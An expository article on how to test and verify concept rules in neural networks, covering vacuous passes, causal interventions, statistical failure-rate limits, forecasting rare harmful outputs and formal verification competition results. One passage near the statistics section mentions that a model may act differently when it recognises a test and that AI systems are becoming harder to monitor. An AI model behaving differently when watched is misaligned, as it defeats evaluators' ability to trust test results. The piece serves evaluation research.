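The vision transformer's compliance was highest when it was least accurate at recognising the signs. One reason is that compliance counts a rule as satisfied when it does not apply. There are eight rules, each for a different sign, such as "a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is octagonal, red and has the word STOP". On a photograph of a give-way sign, the stop-sign rule holds because both of its sides are false. A network that broke one rule on every photograph would still have a compliance of 7/8, or 0.875.

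One of the rules is also wrong as printed. It classifies a sign as no-entry exactly when the sign is round and white with a red border, but speed-limit signs look like that too. A network that labels a speed-limit sign correctly therefore breaks the rule.

Dankworth and Schwalbe warn that compliance can be high in a network that relies on a shortcut, and they do not use it as their main measure. Their warning covers two faults that need different remedies.

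### Rules that no input puts to the test

A rule passes vacuously when no input satisfies its "if" part. If the octagon detector never fires, "red octagonal signs are stop signs" holds on every image, whatever the network does.

The remedy is to report how many inputs satisfy the "if" part and to calculate the pass rate on those alone. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 signs satisfy it and the rule fails on 30 of them. The rule then holds on 99.7% of all the signs but on only 90% of those that satisfy the "if" part. For the emotion network, the inputs that satisfied it were the 255 typical happy faces.

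With truth degrees, the count needs a cut-off, such as a degree of at least 0.5 for the "if" part. Counting the inputs on which the "then" part is false is also useful, because a network that classifies every input as a stop sign satisfies the same rule no matter how often the octagon detector fires.

These counts come from the same detectors that the rule uses, which limits their value. A count of zero can mean that the sample contains no octagons, that the network does not encode them, or that the detector does not work. Images with human labels can rule out the first explanation, but the other two are hard to tell apart. A large count may consist mostly of false positives, or of near-identical photographs of one sign. Even if the detector correctly finds 300 varied octagons, this does not show that the network uses their shape.

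### Rules that hold although the network does not use the concept

Suppose a network recognises stop signs only by the colour of the planted rectangle. As long as the test images also have rectangles, every sign it calls a stop sign is octagonal. The rule "stop signs are octagonal" then holds on every image, many images test it, and the octagon detector may be perfect, but the check still doesn't show that the network ignores shape.

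A concept can be easy to detect in a network that makes little use of it. The vision transformer trained with rectangles could barely classify the original signs, yet its symbol detectors had an average F1 score of 0.444, about twice the 0.223 for the ordinarily trained transformer.

The remedy is to intervene on the concept and see whether the output changes. One way is to edit the image, for example by repainting the octagon as a circle while keeping the colours and the word. Another is to edit the activations. Moving z along the detector's weight vector to

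z′ = z − 2 (v·z + b) v / (v·v)

reverses the sign of the detector's score, since v·z′ + b = −(v·z + b). The rest of the network then runs on z′ instead of z. If "stop sign" is no longer the top answer, that is evidence that the network uses what the detector reads.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran such a test on a truth detector in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They ranked the features by their weight in the detector and, separately, by how strongly the model's True-or-False answer responds to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only 11% to 14%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only on the detector's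 list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Other studies have found the same gap between detecting a concept and influencing the output with it. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a concept was readable from a language model's activations, but shifting the activations along the concept's direction did not steer the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that detectors could often read a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

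A test that takes less compute than a full intervention calculates how fast the output would change with a tiny step along v. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), small changes to the training examples can shift the resulting scores substantially, and a concept's score includes contributions from concepts correlated with it.

Full interventions have limits too. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured each intervention's completeness (how thoroughly it changes the intended concept) and selectivity (how little it changes others). They tested the language model BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". In the final layer, the best method for swapping singular and plural had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. The best method for removing the subject's number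 had a completeness of only 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78.

One possible reason is that the subject of every English sentence is either singular or plural, so the edited activations correspond to no real input. By the same reasoning, changing an octagon into a circle is a fairer test than trying to delete its shape. If an edit is incomplete, the network may still be using what remains of the concept, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the network ignores it. A changed answer may be due to a different concept if the edit altered that one too.

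Editing the input avoids impossible activations, but clean edits are hard to make. People edited Klein's restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food. Two language models acting as judges both accepted only 41% of these edits as changing the food verdict without changing the service verdict or doing other serious damage.

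## What do a pass and a failure say about inputs outside the sample?

A strict inclusion such as "happy faces are smiling" covers every input, so a single happy face that does not smile refutes it. A pass proves the rule only if the sample contains every possible input. Adding a row to the table can lower the rule's truth degree but cannot raise it, so a pass can turn into a failure as the sample grows. A failure is permanent as long as it comes from the network and not from a faulty concept detector.

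Typicality inclusions are less stable. "Typical" means most typical in the sample, so a larger sample can change which inputs the rule is about. The five invented faces from the worked example show this if we use their unrounded activations, start without face a, and then add a and a new face f:

| Sample | Happiest face | Its smile | T(happy) ⊑ smile ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, e | b (happy to degree 0.93) | 0.41 | fails |
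| a, b, c, d, e | a (0.97) | 0.82 | holds |
| a, b, c, d, e, f | f (0.99) | 0.30 | fails |

Face b smiles no more than before, but it stops counting against the rule once a happier face joins the sample.

Such reversals do not become rare in large samples. If the faces are independent random draws without ties, doubling the sample replaces the happiest face half the time, because the happiest face in the doubled sample is equally likely to be in either half. Suppose that each happiest face, old or new, has a 14% chance of breaking the rule, about the share of the emotion network's typical happy faces that smile to a degree below 4/5 (35 of 255). Doubling the sample then reverses the result about 12% of the time, whatever the sample's original size.

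The instability disappears once the typical inputs have the highest possible degree, because no new input can displace them. The happiness outputs of all 255 typical happy faces round to 1, so the one face that breaks "typical happy faces smile to at least 3/5" will still break it however many faces are added to the sample. Rounding has in effect turned the rule into a strict inclusion about faces with a happiness output above 0.9. Without rounding, a happier face is always conceivable, because softmax outputs never reach 1 in exact arithmetic.

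### How high could the failure rate be after a clean run?

A pass cannot prove a rule for all inputs, but it can limit how often the rule fails. Let p be the failure rate, meaning the probability that an input breaks the rule, given that it satisfies the "if" part and comes at random from some source. If m such inputs are independent draws, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^m. With a failure rate of 5%, a hundred draws would all pass only 0.6% of the time, so a clean run of that length is strong evidence against so high a rate. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of a clean run is exactly 5%:

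(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The 95% means that if many people drew samples and calculated limits this way, at least 95% of them would get a limit no lower than the true failure rate, p. It is not the probability that p is below the limit in a particular case, which also depends on what someone believed about p before seeing the sample. For someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely, that probability is also close to 95%.

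When some inputs fail, the limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) states for a classifier's errors. With E failures in m draws, the limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing E or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, ..., E,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of m. The better-known formula for a margin of error, based on the normal curve, is useless here. With no failures, it gives a rate of 0 plus or minus 0. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing programs that learn by trial and error, rejects such approximations because they are unreliable near 0 and 1, and uses Clopper–Pearson instead.

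These are the limits for some of the results on emotion networks, all with n = 5:

| Rule | Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical happy faces show at least one of four muscle movements, at 3/5 | 0 of 255 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Typical happy faces smile, at 3/5 | 1 of 255 | 0.4% | 1.85% |
| Typical happy faces smile, at 4/5 | 35 of 255 | 13.7% | 17.8% |
| Typical fearful faces show at least one of six movements, at 2/5 | 0 of 45 | 0% | 6.4% |
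| The same, at 3/5 | 2 of 45 | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| Typical happy faces have raised cheeks or smile, at 3/5 (happiness-only network) | 0 of 390 | 0% | 0.77% |

These limits illustrate the arithmetic but are not estimates for real use. The four-emotion sample is rebalanced and probably includes altered copies, and both samples come from research collections rather than from settings where the networks would be used. Even if the 0.77% limit were accurate, it would be compatible with the entailment check's counterexample to the last rule.

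A sample is also quite likely to contain no failures when failures are uncommon. If one in a thousand typical happy faces broke a rule, all 255 faces in a sample would pass 77% of the time.

A single failure refutes a universal rule, but it doesn't settle what the failure rate is. Kaur compares how strongly different results favour one failure rate over another. In 520 trials, a run with no failures favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 14 to 1. A single failure still favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would normally produce about five failures. With rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, a run with no failures favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a single failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1, so neither result is strong evidence about which rate is correct.

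The average truth degree also has a lower bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average of m independent values between 0 and 1 is, with 95% confidence, at most √(ln 20 / (2m)) below the observed average. For 255 faces this margin is 0.077. The typical happy faces in the sample smile to an average degree above 4/5, so if they were drawn at random, the average at the source would be at least 0.72 with the same confidence. The worst case can still be much lower than the average, and *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for smaller circuits in models of brain wiring, warns against reading a bound on an average as a guarantee for each case.

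### Which inputs count towards m

Only inputs that satisfy the "if" part of a rule test it. Using all 1,194 test faces for the rule about happy faces would give a limit of 0.25%. This is a correct limit on the share of all faces that are typical happy faces and break the rule, but not on the share of typical happy faces that break it. The first share is low whenever typical happy faces are rare. If the sample contained none of them, the limit would still be 0.25%, even though no face had tested the rule.

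The definition of "typical" has to be fixed before anyone looks at the sample, and "rounds to 1" is a good choice. If "typical" means "happiest in this sample", whether a face counts depends on all the other faces, so the faces that count are not independent draws from one fixed group. The group also changes with sample size, since the happiest of a million faces are likely to be more extreme than the happiest of a thousand. With unrounded activations, usually only one face counts, and if it passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 95%, which is nearly useless.

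With "rounds to 1" and n = 5, whether a face counts depends only on its own happiness output. The rule then concerns the same group of faces at every sample size, and the limit tightens as more of them pass. If no face in the sample rounds to 1, the right result to report is that the sample did not test the rule. Lowering the cut-off until some faces qualify would test a different rule, which nobody had chosen in advance.

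People also need to decide what counts as one draw. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests whether a language model can read every event in a very long text correctly. Each text contains about 43,700 events, but mistakes within a text may be related, so the paper counts each text as one draw, which fails if any event is misread. Kaur describes a published test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts but reported the results by prompt, with four prompts producing a harmful response. This gives a range for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users encounter.

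### Sample sizes for rare failures

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million draws without a failure. About 21% of the emotion network's test faces were typical happy ones, so a sample with that composition would need about 14 million photographs to include 3 million such faces. Running the network on them would take little compute, and they would need no human labels, but finding that many photographs that are independent draws from the right source would be hard.

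*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does the same calculation for a failure rate of one in a billion and gets three billion runs. It also shows how a partial proof can reduce this number. Suppose someone has proved a program correct on all inputs outside a region R, and a share w of the inputs the program will receive falls in R. The overall failure rate is w times the failure rate inside R, so for a target rate τ, about 3w/τ runs inside R without a failure are enough. If the proof covers 99.9% of the inputs the program will receive, three billion runs become three million. If w is below τ, no runs are necessary.

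For a more modest target of 1%, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* gives the exact numbers. A flawless run of 299 texts just meets it. One failure among the 299 raises the limit to 1.6%, and a test that tolerates one failure needs 473 texts. The larger test is more likely to pass a network with a very low failure rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the binomial formula gives a 74% chance that a run of 299 is flawless and a 92% chance that a run of 473 has at most one failure. The tester has to choose between the two tests before starting. Someone who extends the run to 473 only after seeing one failure in 299 has given the network two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

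### When the inputs in use differ from the sample

The limit applies to the source the sample was drawn from. Kaur points out that without further assumptions it implies nothing about another source, because the failures could be concentrated in a kind of input that almost never appears in the sample but is very common in use.

We can extend the limit to inputs in use if we assume a bound on how much the two sources differ. If no kind of typical happy face is more than three times as common in use as in the sample, the failure rate in use is at most three times as high, and a limit of 1.2% becomes 3.5%. This doesn't work for kinds of input that the sample lacks. If they make up a tenth of the typical happy faces in use, and all of them might break the rule, the limit rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.012, or about 11%.

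Researchers introduce a difference themselves when they rebalance how common each emotion is in the sample. This probably changes how many of the faces that the network rates happiest are really angry or afraid, and those faces may break the rule more often.

Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful test prompts for language models with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts in the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may be closer to what people with harmful intentions would write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of prompts from such people that could be used to check this.

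### Copies and clusters

A mirrored photograph shows the same muscle contractions as the original, so it is hardly a new test of the rule. Survey statisticians have a rough formula for this, which Kaur applies to test prompts generated from templates. If inputs come in groups of average size k, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then m inputs carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

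independent ones. If the 255 typical happy faces came in pairs with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 170 faces, and the limit for a clean run would rise from 1.2% to 1.7%. For pairs of exact copies (ρ = 1), it would be 2.3%. Kaur calls the formula a first approximation and recommends reporting, next to the ordinary limit, one from a statistical model that includes the correlation.

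If the researchers made the altered copies before they set the test images aside, some test faces probably also have near-duplicates in the training set. The network may handle those faces more reliably than new ones, and adjusting m doesn't correct for that. The remedy is to split the data by original photograph, or better by person, before making any copies.

### Rules chosen after seeing the results

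Each of the 131,071 "or" combinations of muscle movements gives a candidate rule about happy faces. If every rule had a true failure rate of 1.2%, on average about 5% of them, or more than 6,500, would still pass on all 255 typical faces. Someone who searched the candidates and reported one that had no failures, with an upper limit of 1.2% on its failure rate, would be overstating the evidence.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of rules tried, K. The limit for a clean run is then

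1 − (0.05/K)^(1/m) ≈ (3 + ln K)/m.

For 255 faces, this gives the following limits:

| Rules tried | Limit after a clean run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 36 | 2.5% |
| 131,071 | 5.6% |

The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of K, so a large enough sample can support even a very large search. K is hard to report honestly, because it has to include every rule that somebody tried and dropped. Testing the chosen rule on a fresh sample avoids this problem. *ApproxBrain* certifies candidate circuits on data that played no part in selecting them, where no failures in 32 draws gives a limit of about 9%, and also applies Holm's correction for the number of candidates. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It is never stricter than using 0.05/K for every result.

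The threshold α is a partial exception. If a person tests one rule, looks at the results and reports the highest threshold without failures, the limit on the failure rate needs no correction. Any face that fails at 2/5 also fails at 3/5, so the reported threshold can have a failure rate above the limit only if the lowest threshold with such a rate also passed without a failure. That happens less than 5% of the time. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 98.8% of typical happy faces at the source smile to at least the lowest degree in the sample. The exception does not cover the cut-off for "typical" or the choice of n, because either raising or lowering them can turn failures into passes.

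*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, gives an example of a modest, properly stated result. It reports no false detections among 20 components in a control test, which puts the upper limit on the false detection rate at 13.9%. That is below the 20% tolerance the protocol had fixed beforehand, but the paper notes that the result is no guarantee for kinds of component that the test did not include.

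### Inputs that somebody chooses

A failure rate describes inputs drawn at random, not inputs someone chooses on purpose. If one face in a million breaks a rule, users will rarely submit it by chance, but someone who has found that face can submit it every time. This risk remains unless the sample includes every possible input. Anyone who expects deliberate misuse therefore needs a result that covers every input in some region.

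A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and then even a random sample of test inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Monitoring the model in use could reveal the difference, but several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Statistical certificates for networks

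Several recent methods use such limits to certify, with a given confidence, that a network's failure rate under a given distribution of inputs is below some value. Most of this work concerns robustness or safe outputs, but violations of a concept rule can be counted in the same way as wrong labels.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certificates for regulators based on an existing method called RoMA. RoMA makes many copies of an input, each with small random changes, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong class for each copy. It then tests whether these values follow a normal curve, transforms them if they do not, and uses the curve to estimate the probability of a wrong answer. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the results were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took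 hours.

RoMA goes beyond counting by using a normal curve. If a thousand changed inputs produce no wrong answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of wrong answers. A normal curve fitted to the numbers from the same thousand inputs can give a rate of one in a billion, but nearly all of the extra assurance then comes from assuming that the curve is still right far beyond the data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not hold everywhere, for example for typing errors in the input of language models. They also cite the aviation standard of at most one failure in a billion hours for critical functions. Agreement to within 1% on small networks is too coarse to show that RoMA can measure rates that low. The method does not cover deliberate attacks.

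Other certificates avoid the normal curve by using Hoeffding's inequality, which can require very large samples. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates what share of a network's internal states violate a required behaviour. With about 20,700 queries, its estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true share at 99.9% confidence. The number of queries grows with the square of the precision, so halving the margin takes four times as many. A margin of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion draws at 95% confidence, whereas 3 million draws with no failures are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality needs more draws because it has to hold for every possible failure rate, including those near 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

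Sampling can also help bound a network's output. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) draws inputs from a region and estimates each hidden unit's range from the lowest and highest weighted sums observed there. These ranges are narrower than those a proof would have to allow for. The resulting output bounds hold for at least a chosen fraction of the region, with a chosen confidence, by the same reasoning as the 98.8% for smiles.

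If the distribution of inputs is known exactly, a program can calculate with it directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into pieces, identify those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and keep refining the undecided ones, starting with the most probable. This gives a guaranteed range for the probability that the network is safe. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a network keeps its answer with at least a required probability when random noise disturbs the input. Because it estimates some of the probabilities by sampling, its answers carry a confidence level, which is above 99.99% for nearly all the problems in its tests. For concept rules about photographs, a sample has to stand in for the distribution, because nobody can write down the distribution of happy faces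 as they can for a specified kind of noise.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Truth degrees contain information that is lost when we only count failures. A sample in which every typical happy face smiles to degree 0.9 is more reassuring than one in which many smile to degree 0.61, although both pass at a threshold of 0.6. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) uses this kind of information to forecast rare failures of language models.

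For each test query, they measure the probability q that the model's response shows a harmful behaviour, even if no sampled response does. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), and rank the queries. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggest that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score:

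| Highest of about | Score | Probability of harmful response | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | −2.0 | 0.06% | measured |
| 1,000 queries | −1.5 | 1.1% | measured |
| 10,000 queries | −1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 queries | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |

A thousand queries that each seem fairly safe can indicate that there is a dangerous one among the next hundred thousand. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since it allows a forecast of 2% when the true value is 20%.

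For a concept rule, the score could measure how close each typical input comes to breaking the rule. This would require unrounded activations, because with n = 5 the smile values of all 255 typical faces take too few distinct values to fit a line.

The forecast depends on the sample containing the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts will almost certainly miss it, while ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred of them. The line then describes only the common prompts, so the forecast is too low.

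They also found this in practice when they forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small part for the forecast and a large part for comparison, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They let an input's score influence the training only when this would lower the score, which discourages the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse. This reduced the squared error on new inputs by a factor of 60 in a game where a language model must not reveal a password, and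 by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps. They built both tests so that the small sample would usually lack the most dangerous kind of input. The training could draw on a larger set that did contain it, so the method still needs someone to have collected examples.

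## How does formal verification differ, and can it prove concept properties?

Three million random inputs without a failure show that a rule rarely fails, but an input that breaks it may still exist. Formal verification can rule out such an input. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds everywhere in the region or produces a counterexample. Most regions contain too many inputs to run one by one, so the difficulty is finding a finite computation that covers them all.

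### Running every input

A program can prove a rule by trying every possible input if there are few enough, as with the 432 robots in the MONK's problems. Every network on a computer has finitely many possible inputs, because each number takes up a fixed number of bits. But a network that takes 17 numbers of 32 bits each has 2⁵⁴⁴ possible inputs, a 164-digit number, which is too many to try.

Suppose a network reads a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. An ordinary computer can run the network on all 64⁴ such lists, or about 16.8 million. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ lists, too many to run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses this kind of task, called Max-of-K, to test whether understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible. The networks were transformers, the type behind today's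 language models, reduced to a single layer of attention.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn their explanation of how a network works into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a lower limit on its accuracy. Suppose each smaller number in the list can pull the output away from the right answer by an amount that depends only on that number and the largest one. A proof then has to examine 64² = 4,096 pairs instead of 16.8 million lists. Where the explanation does not fit the network, the program has to assume the worst case, so a poor explanation gives a low limit that is still true.

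Gross and colleagues obtained more efficient proofs this way, and the better their explanation matched the network, the closer the limit came to the real accuracy. The main obstacle was the accumulation of small deviations with no pattern. A hundred deviations of 0.01 in random directions typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives a total of 1. Gross and colleagues also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention layer writes to the output. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases. *Evaluating Explanations* lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that continues the approach.

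The same method could bound the share of inputs that satisfy a concept rule, since satisfying the rule, like giving the right answer, is a yes-or-no result for each input.

### Extending each checked input to its neighbours

Checking one input can also prove a rule for nearby inputs if there is a limit on how fast the output changes. Suppose the output changes by at most Lδ when no input value changes by more than δ. If the rule requires the output to stay below 0.9 and it is 0.7 at a checked input, the margin is 0.2, so every input less than 0.2/L away also satisfies the rule. These inputs form a ball around the checked one, which is a cube if distance means the largest change in any one value. A finite set of checked inputs proves the rule for a whole region if their balls cover it.

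The number of balls needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A ball of radius 0.1 around a single number is an interval of length 0.2, so five of them cover the range from 0 to 1. Two inputs need 5² = 25 balls, and the 17 muscle intensities of the emotion networks need 5¹⁷, or about 7.6 × 10¹¹. No arrangement needs fewer, because each ball is a cube that fills only 0.2¹⁷ of the volume. Balls around the 1,194 test faces would cover at most about one part in 640 million of it.

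A computer that runs a million inputs a second could check 7.6 × 10¹¹ points in nine days. But the radius depends on the network. With L = 10 and a margin of 0.2, the radius shrinks to 0.02 and the number of points rises to 25¹⁷, or about 5.8 × 10²³, which would take the same computer 18 billion years. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, even a radius of 0.1 requires about 10⁵⁴⁸ points.

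A program can compute a safe value for L from the network's weights. For each layer, it adds up the absolute weights going into each unit and takes the largest sum. It then multiplies these largest sums across all layers to get L. This calculation assumes that the worst cases of all the layers coincide, so L is often much larger than the real rate of change, which makes the balls smaller than they need to be.

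### Calculating with ranges instead of points

Verifiers avoid this grid of points by calculating with whole ranges of inputs. Here is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The network computes the distance between its two inputs, so its output y never exceeds 1. A verifier is not given this fact and has to prove y ≤ 1 from the weights.

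The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could have. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU unit outputs between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but does not prove y ≤ 1, because the intervals do not record that the two units are never active at the same time. Bollig's three-unit network, which computes the larger of two numbers, has the same problem: for inputs up to 1, intervals give an upper bound of 2.

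Splitting on a ReLU unit restores the connection. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 holds at all of the infinitely many points in the square.

Splitting the input region also works here:

| Inputs considered | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | Interval bound on y |
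|---|---|---|---|
| The whole square | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| x₁ ≤ ½ | −1 to ½ | −½ to 1 | 1.5 |
| x₁ ≤ ½ and x₂ ≤ ½ | −½ to ½ | −½ to ½ | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ ½ and x₂ ≥ ½ | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The two remaining quarters mirror the last two rows, so four interval calculations prove the claim. Covering the square with balls is much less efficient. The weights give L = 4, which is twice the real rate. Proving even y ≤ 1.1 takes 100 points with balls of radius 0.05.

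The strongest current tools use linear bounds, which keep track of how a unit depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Adding up the lines for the two units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because x₁ and x₂ cancel. This proves the claim without any splitting.

On larger networks, linear bounds are rarely tight enough by themselves, so verifiers combine bounds and splits in a procedure called branch and bound:

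1. Calculate a bound on the output over the region.
2. If the bound proves the property, this region is finished.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as one where the bound is highest. If the property fails there, report the counterexample and stop.
4. If it does not fail, split the region or a unit into two cases and repeat the procedure for each.

The claim y ≤ 0.95 is false. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, which is highest at (1, 0). Running the network at that point gives 1, so the point is a counterexample. Random sampling can easily miss every counterexample, because the claim fails only in two small corners that make up 0.25% of the square. The probability that all sampled points satisfy the claim is 0.9975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78 for 100 random points and about 0.08 for 1,000.

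Each split can double the number of cases, and since the problem is NP-complete, no method is likely to avoid exponential growth on every network. Small regions are easier because most units stay on the same side of zero throughout and need no splitting. For this reason, many proofs about image networks concern tiny changes to a single photograph.

### What the answers guarantee

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but not complete, because they may be too loose to decide whether the property holds. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is both sound and complete, because only linear problems remain once it has split every unit.

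Checking a sample is not a sound way to decide whether a property holds across a whole region, because the check can pass even if the property fails at an untested input. Reporting "no counterexample found" instead of "proved" avoids the error but leaves the question unanswered.

Even when a verification method is sound, bugs in a program that implements it can make the program report false proofs.

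### Results from the verification competition

Developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. As reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. These are some of its results from the main and extended tracks:

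| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentences that keep their class when reworded | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small pixel changes, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small pixel changes, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small pixel changes, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
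| Pixel changes, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, but some of these allow only a single pixel to change. For vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems unsolved, even though no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. The shares of problems solved do not represent typical images, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems exclude those that a basic method could prove.

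Other tasks included limits on the error of a database index, the stability of a drone controller, and estimates of how long an aircraft part will last. Most of these rules refer to quantities the network receives or outputs directly.

The competition also tested the verifiers themselves, using a set of 50 problems that each have a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but CORA reported proofs for 18 of the problems and NeuralSAT for 12. Another tool, NNV, can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so the two tools conflict on at least 19 problems.

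SobolBox, another entrant, comes close to a sample check. It spreads points evenly over the region, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and reports that the property holds if it finds no counterexample. Its developer describes these passes as "high-confidence but unsound". On the 1,080 problems about sentences, SobolBox found 215 counterexamples and reported 816 passes, while α,β-CROWN found 647 counterexamples. On 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, much like the ones in Wurm's proof, SobolBox got 33 wrong. These results show how often such a search can miss counterexamples, although its points are not a random sample from real use.

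The number of wrong passes among the 816 depends on rounding. Kaulen and colleagues counted 21 when a counterexample had to break the property exactly, and 403 when they allowed a tolerance of one in a million. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so the same input can break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers tightened this rule for the 2026 competition. Tolerance can enlarge the region, so that one tool correctly proves a property while another finds a "counterexample" just outside it. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the region. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use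 the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

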